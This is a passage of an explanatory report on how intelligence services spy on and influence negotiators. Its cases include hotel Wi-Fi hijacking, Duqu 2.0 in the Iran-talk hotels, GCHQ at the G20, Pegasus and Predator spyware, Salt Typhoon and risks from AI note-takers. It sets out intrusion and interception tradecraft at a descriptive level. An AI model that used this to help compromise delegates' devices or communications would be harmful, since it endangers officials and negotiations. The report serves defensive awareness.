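The change on 16 July made the attack simpler, because device codes let the attackers into accounts without malware. In an ordinary device-code attack, a wary delegate can ask why a stranger has sent a code. Here the request seems to be part of connecting to the Wi-Fi, which Microsoft thought might make people more likely to believe it.

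Microsoft also said the group used AI to support a significant portion of its operations. The published evidence for this is limited. ChocoShell's code has full comments explaining each decision, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections, and Microsoft thought an AI tool might have helped write it. Careful programmers write such comments too, though they rarely leave them in software meant for covert use. Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the investigation and may have seen unpublished evidence in their own records.

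### Who the campaign was after

No public report names a diplomatic or AI governance meeting as a victim of CaptiveCrunch. ReliaQuest found compromised gateways, mostly at hotels, in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The affected visitors worked in fields including finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and ReliaQuest concluded that the attackers were very probably targeting travelling employees wherever they connected. The AI summit in New Delhi took place in February, before the earliest tampering Microsoft has described.

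However, ReliaQuest's customers are companies, so its sample is skewed towards their staff. Microsoft says that Storm-2945's parent group, Midnight Blizzard, mainly targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT providers, and that its objectives rarely change. An attacker who controls a hotel gateway catches whoever is staying there and can decide later which guests are of interest.

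In July 2017 a group with suspected links to Russian military intelligence probably ran a campaign through hotels in eight countries, most of them European, to steal passwords from government and business travellers. Fortune's *Hackers With Ties to Russia Target Hotels Across Europe* (2017) reports these findings from the security company FireEye.

ReliaQuest at first saw a resemblance to that same group, APT28, because APT28 had tampered with the DNS settings of home and office routers in a campaign that the authorities disrupted in April 2026. Capraro and colleagues did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28. They had found no shared servers or code, and the hotel attackers redirected every request, while APT28 had redirected only selected ones, which they noted might point to a less careful operator. Microsoft, which had also investigated the router campaign, then attributed CaptiveCrunch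 to a group under a different Russian service, the SVR, and the carelessness fits Google's view of that group.

Nobody has established how the attackers got into the gateways. ReliaQuest suggested, with low to medium confidence, that they got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected by weak or reused passwords. Microsoft noticed that several affected networks had similar equipment and management systems, and raised the possibility that the attackers had access to services that many venues share. If so, a hotel that ran its own network well could still expose its guests through a supplier, and an organiser would not find the problem by inspecting the hotel.

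### The hotels of the Iran nuclear talks

The best evidence that spies prepared a diplomatic venue in advance comes from the talks between Iran and six world powers that led to the July 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Early that year the Moscow security company Kaspersky discovered malware in its own network. It was a new version of Duqu, spyware that researchers had first identified in 2011, and the company called it Duqu 2.0.

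Kaspersky then searched its customers' computers for the same program. Entous and Yadron (2015), in *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company found it at three luxury European hotels, while thousands of other hotels tested clean. The researchers were puzzled until they realised that all three had hosted the nuclear talks.

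According to Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels*, the first hacked hotel to be discovered was a well-known venue for the talks. The second had no obvious connection with them, but a couple of weeks later the researchers learned that negotiators had met there too. One of Kaspersky's partners found the third in its own search. The intruders infected the first two hotels about two to three weeks before the negotiators arrived, and the third some time in 2014. The Week's *Cybersecurity firm* gives the same two to three weeks for all three hotels, but Nextgov's account is more detailed.

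The timing of the first two infections is better evidence that the talks were the target than the fact that all three infected hotels hosted them. Nextgov names six hotels where the talks took place. If Kaspersky had tested only 1,000 hotels, including all six, and three infections had fallen among them at random, the chance of all three hitting a venue of the talks would have been (6 × 5 × 4) / (1,000 × 999 × 998), or about one in eight million. But real infections are not random, because hotels of this class also receive heads of state, bankers and other delegations, and a spy might have wanted any of them.

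The malware had more than 100 modules, including one that compressed video, possibly from the hotels' security cameras, and others that dealt with telephones and Wi-Fi. According to Nextgov, the intruders could have switched on microphones in lifts, computers and alarm systems, and they seem to have got into front-desk computers, which would have let them see who was in which room. Kaspersky did not know what the intruders had done with the malware.

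All of this ran on the hotels' machines, so a delegation could have been overheard even if its own laptops were clean. The hotels would also have struggled to find Duqu 2.0, because it stayed in the computers' memory and tried to remove every trace from their disks. According to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), the attackers used the central server that manages a network's computers to send them a program of about half a megabyte at regular intervals. They saved the full 18-megabyte version for machines that interested them.

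A Swiss investigation provided some corroboration of Kaspersky's findings. On 12 May 2015, four weeks before Kaspersky published them, the Swiss authorities searched a property in Geneva and seized computer equipment (Nebehay, 2015, *Swiss and Austrians probe possible cyberattack on Iran nuclear talks*). Prosecutors later said that espionage software had infected a significant number of computers at a Geneva hotel. A source identified it as the Hotel President Wilson, where the talks had taken place a month before the investigation began, and said that the tip-off came from Swiss intelligence (Swissinfo, *Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*). The prosecutors halted the case in November 2016 because they had no evidence of who was responsible.

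Their statement did not name the malware, and Kaspersky never named the three hotels, so the match between the two is only probable. Kaspersky had also contacted police in several countries before it went public, so the Swiss tip-off may not have been independent of its work.

Current and former US officials told the Wall Street Journal that they believed Duqu was an Israeli tool. Israel denied spying on the talks, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Kaspersky named no country. It found clues in the code that it thought the attackers had planted to mislead investigators, including the nickname of a Chinese military hacker. It also said that the group behind the 2011 version had worked less on Fridays, had not worked on Saturdays, and had started its week on Sunday. That matches an Israeli working week, but the pattern comes from the older operation, and by 2014 the attackers were hiding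 such traces much more thoroughly.

The case came to light because the group also broke into Kaspersky, a security company. Kaspersky believes the attackers bet that they would remain undetected. Without that break-in, the hotel infections might still be unknown. Other groups may have infected hotels in Geneva, where the UN holds its AI dialogue and the next AI summit will meet, without exposing themselves this way.

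### When the host is listening

Unlike foreign spies, who have to break into a hotel, the host state can prepare the venue for spying itself, often legally. Britain did so when it held the G20 presidency in 2009. The Guardian revealed the operation in June 2013 from documents copied by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents covered the leaders' summit in London in April 2009 and a meeting of finance ministers that September.

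GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, set up internet cafés for the delegates. The computers had software that intercepted email and recorded keystrokes, so delegates who checked their mail there gave GCHQ their passwords. According to an internal document, the passwords would remain useful after the conference. The agency also got into delegates' BlackBerry phones and let 45 analysts see live who was calling whom. At the September meeting it targeted the Turkish finance minister and possibly 15 members of his delegation to learn where Turkey stood on the commitments from April and how willing it was to cooperate.

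The documents give the host's own account of its methods, so the evidence is much stronger than in most cases in this field. The British government declined to comment. Turkey and Britain were, and still are, NATO allies. GCHQ wanted ordinary negotiating information about economic policy, which AI summits also produce in quantity.

Most delegates would not use an internet café now, but they still accept services from the organiser. A conference app could collect contacts and locations, and a live transcription service must receive everything said in the room. No public evidence shows that a host has used either to spy on guests at an AI summit. The 2009 case shows that a host with an interest in the outcome may turn first to guest services as a way to spy.

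A host country that controls the national telephone and internet companies can also spy through them. In *Frozen in transit* (2025), Microsoft described how a Russian group it calls Secret Blizzard spied on diplomats in Moscow through access at the level of internet providers inside Russia. The group put a diplomat's device behind a captive portal, which set off the same Windows connection test that CaptiveCrunch exploits. The device then received malware disguised as a security product, and the malware made the device trust false versions of websites. The US government says that Secret Blizzard belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The diplomats' traffic already passed through companies within the FSB's reach, so the group did not need to break into a hotel.

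Microsoft recommends that travellers worried about CaptiveCrunch use mobile data instead of hotel Wi-Fi. This is good advice if a foreign intelligence service has hacked the hotel's router. It offers less protection if the host state is listening, because a local mobile connection still passes through the network of an operator that the host licenses and can often compel to cooperate.

A host government also learns a lot through routine administration. Accreditation forms contain names, photographs and passport numbers, and the security plan shows who is travelling with whom and who sleeps where. The host may supply drivers and interpreters. Its police can keep a visiting delegation's technicians out of a room for safety reasons. Anyone who finds a microphone has to complain to the host government, which may have planted it.

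The American and Chinese governments have both had the host's advantage in 2026, since each has hosted the other's leader. Neither has publicly accused the other of bugging those meetings. Meeting in a third country may not be safer, since the Iran talks appear to have been spied on in Geneva, which was meant to be neutral ground.

### Antennas in a hotel car park

Host countries also catch other countries' spies. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. The four men had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports. The boot of their rental car, parked at the Marriott hotel next door, held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks at short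 range, with an antenna hidden under a coat and pointed at the OPCW building.

The Dutch government put them on a flight to Moscow the same day and disclosed the operation that October. It identified them as members of the GRU and said British intelligence had helped. The Russian government described the visit as routine. The evidence is unusually good because the men left their equipment behind. It includes a taxi receipt for a trip from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport, and a laptop with a record of the Wi-Fi networks it had joined.

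One of those networks was in Lausanne, at a hotel that hosted an anti-doping conference in September 2016. An American indictment, published on the day of the Dutch announcement, alleges that two of the four officers broke into the hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to compromise the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official staying there. Colleagues elsewhere then allegedly used the official's stolen login to enter the Canadian organisation's network. The charges have never come to trial because the accused are in Russia, but they describe in detail how a state can use a conference hotel to reach an institution in another country.

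The physical approach costs more than sending emails and puts officers at risk of arrest, but it makes sense when remote attacks have failed or when the target's Wi-Fi is only reachable from nearby. An AI safety institute whose systems are hard to attack from abroad may therefore be easier to reach when its staff travel to a joint testing exercise and connect from a hotel.

### Microphones in the room

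A room can be bugged long before anyone schedules a meeting in it. In 2004, Australia was negotiating with newly independent Timor-Leste over revenue from Greater Sunrise, a gas field in the sea between them. A former Australian intelligence officer, known publicly only as Witness K, later alleged that Australia's foreign intelligence service had hidden listening devices in the Timorese cabinet offices in Dili, using an Australian aid project to renovate the building as cover. The two governments signed a treaty in January 2006 that divided the revenue equally and postponed settling their maritime boundary for 50 years.

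Timor-Leste began arbitration in 2013 to have the treaty declared invalid, arguing that Australia had not negotiated in good faith. That December, Australia's domestic security service raided the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and seized documents and data. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to intervene.

On 3 March 2014, in two votes of 12 to 4, the court ordered Australia to keep the seized material under seal and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. By 15 votes to 1, it also ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about the arbitration, future negotiations on the maritime boundary or related proceedings. The order was an interim measure about the lawyer's papers and communications, though people sometimes cite it as a judgment against the bugging. Australia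 returned the material in 2015, Timor-Leste withdrew the case, and the court never ruled on the bugging.

Australia has not officially confirmed the bugging, but it prosecuted both men for disclosing protected information. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, and the government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022. Those prosecutions make it hard to believe the story was invented.

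Timor-Leste owned the building but lost the advantages of a host because of a contractor. Similar suspicions arose about the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese company built. Le Monde reported in January 2018 that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years and that technicians had found hidden microphones. The Chinese government called the report absurd, and African Union officials publicly played it down. The African Union coordinates its members' policy on AI. Its members, like many states in the UN's AI dialogue, often rely on foreign donors for offices and equipment.

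In the most recent case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that the company's executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. No court has yet tested the accusation.

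If the accusation is true, the company had let in the person who planted the device. Executives at a company like OpenAI discuss unreleased models, security failures and what to tell governments, so a recorder there could reveal the company's position before its representatives reach any official meeting. Checks at the door do little to stop a colleague with a valid pass, and a search the evening before will miss a recorder brought in the next morning.

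## Spyware and interception of delegates' phones

A delegate's phone can expose more than a recorder hidden in a conference room, which picks up only that room and only until somebody finds it. Delegates carry their phones to the meeting and the dinner afterwards, use them for late calls to the ministry, and often keep drafts on them. Outsiders can access these conversations through spyware on the phone, interception in the telephone network, or a note-taking or translation app that the delegate has chosen to use.

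Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so the companies that carry the message cannot read it. How much this protects delegates depends on where an eavesdropper intercepts the message.

| Route | What it yields | Does end-to-end encryption help? | Where the traces are |
|---|---|---|---|
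| Spyware on the phone | Messages, files, location and live sound | No, because the software reads messages after the phone has unscrambled them | On the phone, in system logs that few owners can interpret |
| Interception in the telephone network | Who called whom, when and roughly where, plus the content of ordinary calls and texts | Yes for content, only partly for the pattern of contacts | With the phone company |
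| Note-takers, translation apps and assistants | A recording or transcript, often with a summary | No, because the service takes part in the conversation | In the user's account and on the provider's servers |

### How spyware gets onto a phone

Spyware secretly collects messages, files, sound or location data from a phone or computer. Private companies sell it to governments. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa. These products are sold as working systems that require little technical skill, so states without a large intelligence service can also spy on delegates' phones.

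Some infections require the target to tap a link. The link opens a page that may imitate a news site, and code on the page uses a flaw in the phone's browser to install the spyware. A cautious delegate can avoid this kind of infection by not tapping the link.

Other infections need no tap. A phone processes some incoming data before its owner touches it, for example to draw a preview of a picture. The attacker sends data that triggers a flaw in that process and makes the phone run the attacker's instructions. One such tool, FORCEDENTRY, used files that looked like ordinary animated images, which the iPhone opened automatically. Training people to distrust links does not prevent these infections, because the owner does not have to open anything.

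In recent years, Pegasus has often not survived a restart, so the customer has had to infect the phone again. This affects how to interpret the Armenian figures below.

### Twenty-seven infections in nine months

The best-documented use of spyware around a negotiation comes from the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Their second war over the disputed region began in September 2020 and ended with a ceasefire on 9 November that confirmed Azerbaijan's gains. A year later, Apple warned some users around the world that state-sponsored attackers might have targeted them. Several Armenians took their phones to Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, and its Armenian partner CyberHUB-AM. In May 2023, the two organisations, together with the Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and an independent researcher, concluded that Pegasus spyware had targeted the Apple devices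 of 12 people between October 2020 and December 2022.

The person closest to the negotiations was Anna Naghdalyan, the Armenian foreign ministry's spokeswoman until the end of May 2021. Citizen Lab's *Armenia-Azerbaijan Conflict* (2023) lists 27 infections of her phone from October 2020 to July 2021. While she was spokeswoman, France, Russia and the United States each tried to mediate, and she travelled in the entourage of two foreign ministers. She told Access Now that her phone held "all the information about the developments during the war".

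Kristinne Grigoryan, the national human rights ombudsperson, met her Azerbaijani counterpart on 5 September 2022, and they exchanged mobile numbers. The counterpart never answered Grigoryan's calls or messages. Pegasus infected Grigoryan's iPhone on or around 4 October. An attacker needs the target's number or account name to send a silent exploit, but many people had Grigoryan's number because she was a public official, so the exchange proves little.

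Several of the infections fall close to rounds of diplomacy:

| Infection | Diplomacy at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Naghdalyan, between 11 and 13 October 2020 | Russia had brokered a truce in Moscow on 10 October |
| Naghdalyan, between 13 and 19 October 2020 | A second truce, which France helped to broker, began on 18 October |
| Naghdalyan, between 24 and 28 October 2020 | A third truce, which the United States brokered, began on 26 October |
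| Naghdalyan, between 7 and 18 November 2020 | The ceasefire of 9 November ended the war |
| Grigoryan, on or around 4 October 2022 | The two countries' leaders met in Prague on 6 October |

The infection periods for Naghdalyan cover all but two days between 11 and 28 October 2020, so almost any event in those weeks would have fallen inside one. This makes the match between infections and events less close than it looks. If restarting her phone kept removing the spyware, the 27 infections may reflect one standing decision to watch her rather than 27 separate ones. The dates do support the conclusion that somebody began watching a foreign ministry spokeswoman in the middle of a war and continued for nine months.

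Most of the other victims were not officials. They include two journalists at the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a university lecturer on Azerbaijani politics, a former ombudsman of Nagorno-Karabakh and the co-founder of an opposition television channel. Five people stayed anonymous, among them a United Nations official whose employer had not agreed to publicity. Amnesty International's *Armenia/Azerbaijan* (2023) describes a first cluster of infections during the political crisis after the defeat and a second in 2022, around renewed fighting and peace talks. A spy can learn a good deal about what a government will accept from the people its ministers brief and the critics they fear.

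The investigators did not name the operator, for reasons that apply to most spyware cases. Traces on an infected phone identify the product, but NSO Group has many customers, and nothing the analysts found on these phones showed which one was responsible. The Citizen Lab also scans the internet for Pegasus servers and checks which networks have recently looked up their addresses. It found two suspected operators in Azerbaijan. One, which it calls YANAR, appeared to target only people inside the country. The other, BOZBASH, also had targets in Armenia, but the method does not link it to any of the 12 phones.

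Azerbaijan had an obvious motive. Armenia's government had one too, because several victims had criticised it. Researchers believe Armenia's government used Predator, but Access Now knew of no technical evidence that it had ever used Pegasus, while there is substantial evidence that Azerbaijan did. On the public evidence, Azerbaijan is the more likely operator, at least for Naghdalyan, though Armenia's government could have spied on its own spokeswoman.

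Nobody has shown what the operator learned or whether it changed any terms. The case covers only Armenians who sought help and whose devices the analysts could examine. Many others received Apple's warning, but the investigators could not reach a conclusion about them without access to their data. The phones of the ministers who negotiated the ceasefire do not appear in the findings, possibly only because nobody outside the government examined them.

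### Predator links and the agreement with Vietnam

In 2023 the X account @Joseph_Gordon16 replied to public figures with links that led to Predator spyware. Many of the links imitated articles from real news outlets. Amnesty International (2023) listed European Parliament President Roberta Metsola, Taiwanese President Tsai Ing-wen and German Ambassador to the United States Emily Haber among the targets. According to The Hill, the account also tagged US Representative Michael McCaul and Senators John Hoeven, Chris Murphy and Gary Peters.

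The US and Vietnamese governments were then negotiating a closer partnership, which they announced when President Biden visited Hanoi that September. Valuetainment, a media company summarising the Washington Post's report, says the hacking attempt coincided with those talks and failed. Amnesty wrote that Vietnamese agents, or people acting for them, "may be behind" the campaign. The evidence includes the account's close links to Vietnam and an apparent contract between the Ministry of Public Security and a company connected with the spyware.

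The timing alone does not show that the partnership was the motive. Tsai and Metsola had no part in it, though McCaul chaired the House foreign affairs committee. The link to a negotiation is clearer for another group of targets. Amnesty International observed the same account targeting researchers and officials who worked on EU and UN policy against illegal fishing, starting in April 2023. The European Commission had given Vietnam a "yellow card" in 2017, a formal warning that can lead to a ban on fish exports to the EU. Officials who decide whether to lift such a warning hold information worth a lot of money to the country that received it.

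The method was clumsy, because everyone, including researchers, can see a link in a public reply, and anybody might tap it. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN, EU, US and Taiwanese officials allegedly targeted with Predator spyware*, Predator's operators can install it without a tap, and it can record sound and take data from messaging apps on an Android phone. A more careful customer would probably have avoided public posts.

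Officials have remained targets of spyware. Finland's foreign ministry disclosed in January 2022 that Pegasus had infected the phones of Finnish diplomats abroad. In November 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that several groups were using commercial spyware against users of messaging apps, mainly current and former senior government, military and political officials, as well as civil society organisations. CISA did not name the targets or say how many there were.

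In June 2025, the American phone-security company iVerify reported unusual crashes on a few iPhones belonging to people connected with governments, political campaigns, media organisations and AI companies in the United States and the EU. It thought someone might have attacked the phones through iMessage without the owners having to tap anything. Apple disagreed and blamed an ordinary software bug. iVerify never recovered any spyware, so the crashes are at most a reason to investigate further, though an attack that leaves no files behind would be hard to confirm.

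### The Copenhagen climate conference

Interception in the network does not require access to the phone. The best-known document about its use around a multilateral conference is a US National Security Agency (NSA) briefing paper dated 7 December 2009, the opening day of the climate talks in Copenhagen. Edward Snowden copied the paper, and the Danish newspaper Information and the Huffington Post published it in January 2014.

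The World (2014) describes a paper of barely more than a page that mostly resembles a news summary. The paper's last two paragraphs, both short, are marked as top-secret material from intercepted communications. The first refers to a report on China's efforts to coordinate its position with India, and to Denmark's secret plan to rescue the conference if the talks went badly. It adds that the NSA and its foreign partners would keep sending updates. The second expresses confidence that signals intelligence would help keep the American negotiators well informed throughout the two weeks.

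The paper shows that the NSA had collected intelligence on other delegations' plans and intended to collect more. It does not say whether that intelligence came from phones, email or a partner service, and it cannot show what the agency obtained during the conference, because it dates from before the negotiations got going. The World speculated that interception may have tipped off the Americans about a private meeting of China and other countries that President Obama walked into on the last day.

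Grist reports that an anonymous member of the Danish team told the newspaper Information of often being "completely taken aback" by what the Americans knew. Another Danish source told the BBC that the team had not encrypted its email and had done little after finding Chinese viruses on its computers. But the source said the Americans did not need interception to get the Danish draft agreement, because news agencies had a copy two weeks before the conference. According to the BBC's *Emissions impossible*, the source also doubted that spying could have saved the deal, because the American and Chinese positions were incompatible and everybody knew it.

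Britain's GCHQ also sent an officer to Copenhagen, and to the next conference in Cancún, to pass intelligence to British negotiators, according to Statewatch's *DENMARK* (2014). Some delegations had already taken precautions. King's *Documents from whistleblower reveal extensive intelligence operation at 2009 COP15 meeting* cites an EU diplomat who said the bloc rarely printed sensitive documents and often treated private discussion rooms as if they were monitored.

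### Salt Typhoon

China's intelligence services have since gained access to the phone companies themselves. A Chinese state-backed group that security companies call Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine major American telephone and internet providers, including Verizon and AT&T, in a campaign made public in 2024. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group targeted the phones of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

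The intruders mostly used known flaws in routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. NSA, CISA and FBI report in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) that the intruders in some cases set a router to copy the traffic passing through it and send the copy elsewhere through a hidden connection. Some of their activity appeared in the logs as if it came from inside the network. People using phones on that network would not notice.

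The group collected at least three kinds of information. The largest set was call records, without audio or text, mostly of people around Washington, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For a much smaller number of people, mainly in government or politics, the group also got the content of calls and texts. CISA and the FBI stated in November 2024 that it had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. The group also got into the systems phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign service could use these systems to find out which of its own people the FBI was watching.

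Call records can help an intruder spy on a negotiation even without the content of the calls. Suppose a delegation's head rings the trade ministry after every session, but after one session rings the defence ministry twice and then a chip company. An intruder with those records can guess which clause caused trouble. Calls over an encrypted app are not listed in the phone company's billing records, but the company can still see that the phone is active, where it is and which services it contacts. The American agencies warned that stolen telephone data, combined with intrusions into hotels and transport companies, could let Chinese services track people's communications and movements around the world.

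Estimates of the scale differ because people count different things. Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said that more than 80 countries were affected (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026) and that the group had stolen information directly from well over a million Americans (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*, 2026). The second figure covers everyone whose information was stolen, and the group heard the conversations of far fewer people. Nextgov also cites a Telegraph report that the group targeted the calls of senior officials in Downing Street.

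It is unclear whether the intruders have gone. In December 2025 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said he believed they were still inside and that agencies had given him conflicting accounts (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). In February 2026 Machtinger described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing". T-Mobile did better than most. Its specialist team searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, and then its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A visiting delegate could not have made such a search.

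In August 2026, a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned companies had kept equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is suspicious, but internet traffic crosses many networks, so the route alone does not show that the company helped Salt Typhoon.

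The older weakness is Signaling System 7, or SS7, a protocol that phone networks use to exchange the information needed to connect calls and serve travelling customers. Someone with access to it can locate a phone and, on poorly protected networks, divert its texts. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA said that outsiders could readily compromise American networks "from anywhere in the world". The agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have allowed Congress to prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches. Gallagher's sources weaken his argument slightly, since they say the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in.

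Encrypted apps are the best available defense against a compromised phone company, and Machtinger included end-to-end encryption among the basic protections. These apps do not protect a delegate whose phone has spyware on it, or one who has let an attacker link a second device to the account.

### Note-takers, translators and assistants

A delegate who uses an AI note-taker deliberately sends the conversation to an outside company. Some of these tools join a video call as an extra participant, transcribe it live and connect to the user's calendar, as Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026) explains. Others record through a phone or laptop on the table. A language model then writes a summary, which the tool may send to everyone on the call. Translation apps and voice assistants also send speech to an outside company when they process it on a server instead of on the device.

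Encryption protects the recording on its way to the provider, but the provider must decrypt it to transcribe it. Users often do not know where the provider stores the recording or for how long. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that some companies resell the data or train their models on transcripts, and that privacy advocates fear the tools are creating voiceprints, profiles that can identify a person by voice. An intruder would find searchable transcripts labelled with speakers' names.

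Courts can also obtain confidential material. Bussewitz describes a February 2026 order in which a federal judge in New York made a criminal defendant give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers. He had shared them with Anthropic's Claude, and so with a third party. Diplomatic papers have different legal protection, but a professor's notes from a track II dialogue have very little. A court in the AI provider's country might obtain them without the other participants knowing.

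A participant who uses an AI tool to summarize a meeting exposes everyone else in it. At AI governance meetings, the tool's provider may also have a direct interest in the contents, because a rule on advanced models would bind the companies whose models write the summaries. Bussewitz's cases come from law firms and personnel departments, so the danger to diplomacy is inferred from how the tools work.

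Several public bodies have restricted them:

- The European Commission barred AI agents from an online meeting for the first time in April 2025, with a slide on meeting etiquette that read "No AI Agents are allowed", according to Jackson (2025), in *'No AI Agents are Allowed.' EU Bans Use of AI Assistants*. It confirmed the rule but gave no reasons (Report's *EU Commission bars ‘AI agents’ from joining online meetings* (2025)).
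- The European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on its work devices because some of them send data to cloud services, and it urged members to take similar care with their own devices, according to Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices*.
- The information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria wants outsiders to declare any generative AI tool at the start of a meeting. In sensitive meetings its staff may then choose to speak only in general terms, as iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings* reports.
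- Australia's finance department ties the choice of tool to the sensitivity of the information. Its guidance of March and April 2026 allows public chatbots only for unofficial and non-sensitive official material (IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*).

The Australian finance rule is the most useful model for a negotiation because a delegate can apply it without knowing how each product works. The Commission's ban is easy to enforce against a bot that appears in the participant list. It does not stop someone from using a phone beside the laptop to transcribe the call from the loudspeaker, which the other participants cannot see.

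## Influence operations around negotiations

An influence operation aims to change what delegates decide, or what the public at home will let them decide, so it needs an audience. Espionage can succeed without anyone noticing, and a spy who reads a delegation's messages wants the delegates to carry on as before.

Influence operations and lobbying both aim to change decisions, and some lobbyists work for governments, but influence operations hide who is behind the message. When an embassy briefs journalists before a summit, the journalists know the source and can discount what they hear. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) centres its definition of influence operations on deception, usually by hiding their origin, sponsor or coordination. The definition also covers private firms and political movements that act for no government.

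The same article can be open advocacy or part of an influence operation, depending on whether its source is disclosed. Anthropic traced a network of fake accounts and a fake news site in Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. The site republished articles from Xinhua, Sputnik and other state-aligned outlets as independent Malaysian reporting, removing the outlets' names, which readers would have seen on a site such as Xinhua's own.

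A consultant who dines with a delegate without disclosing payments from a foreign government is harder to classify. The failure to disclose may be a crime in the United States, which requires many agents of foreign governments to register. Elsewhere it may be improper but legal. Influence operations can also overlap with espionage, because an impostor can collect a delegate's views and plant a false claim in the same conversation.

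Investigators often grade the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories, up to Category Six, require evidence of wide public attention or an effect on policy. The scale suits public campaigns better than diplomacy, because a forged letter that only one minister reads would score near the bottom even if the minister acted on it.

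### Impersonating officials

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened a Signal account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. In a cable of 3 July, the State Department wrote that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals" with AI-generated text and voice messages, according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The impostor left voicemails imitating Rubio's voice for at least two of the five and sent a text message inviting one person to talk on Signal.

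The department warned every American embassy and consulate in a cable that did not name the recipients of the messages (Fortune, 2025). It saw no direct cyber threat to itself but noted that information shared with a third party could be exposed if the impostor had compromised any of the targets (Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025)). Although that headline uses the word "tricked", there is no public evidence that any of the five believed the messages or gave anything away.

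Nobody has publicly established who was behind them either. The sender may have been working for a state that wanted to mislead the ministers, or trying to steal access to their accounts, as the hackers who posed as Congressman Moolenaar did that summer. The sender may also have been an ordinary fraudster.

Impostors have also faked live conversations, which is harder than faking a voicemail. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left his post as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. A frank answer would have revealed a senior senator's position, and the caller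 could also have published it.

In a case that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, and sent more than 30 of them a made-up news headline at the same moment. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

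Impersonation also makes people doubt genuine messages. Krishnamoorthi (2025), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned the FBI and the director of national intelligence that people would now be sceptical of real emails from the committee. An official using the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 might act on a false alert, or lose hours checking a real one. A real alert would probably be sent in a hurry, by someone the recipient has met once or twice.

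### Organisations that hide a government

Thousands of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have consultative status at the United Nations, which lets them attend meetings of the Human Rights Council in Geneva, speak there and host events. The UN expects them to act free from government interference. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined the 106 NGOs that the UN lists under China, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. People with government or party posts held senior positions in 46 of them, and ten took more than half of their funding from the state. Every Chinese NGO must register with a ministry and accept official supervision, and ICIJ did not treat this alone as a tie.

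The number of Chinese NGOs on the council's speaker lists rose from three in 2018 to 33 in 2024. Those 33 appeared about 300 times, and ICIJ found no criticism of China in their statements. When the council concluded its review of China's human rights record in 2024, it gave NGOs ten speaking slots. Chinese groups that ICIJ classed as government-organised took five of them, leaving fewer for independent groups.

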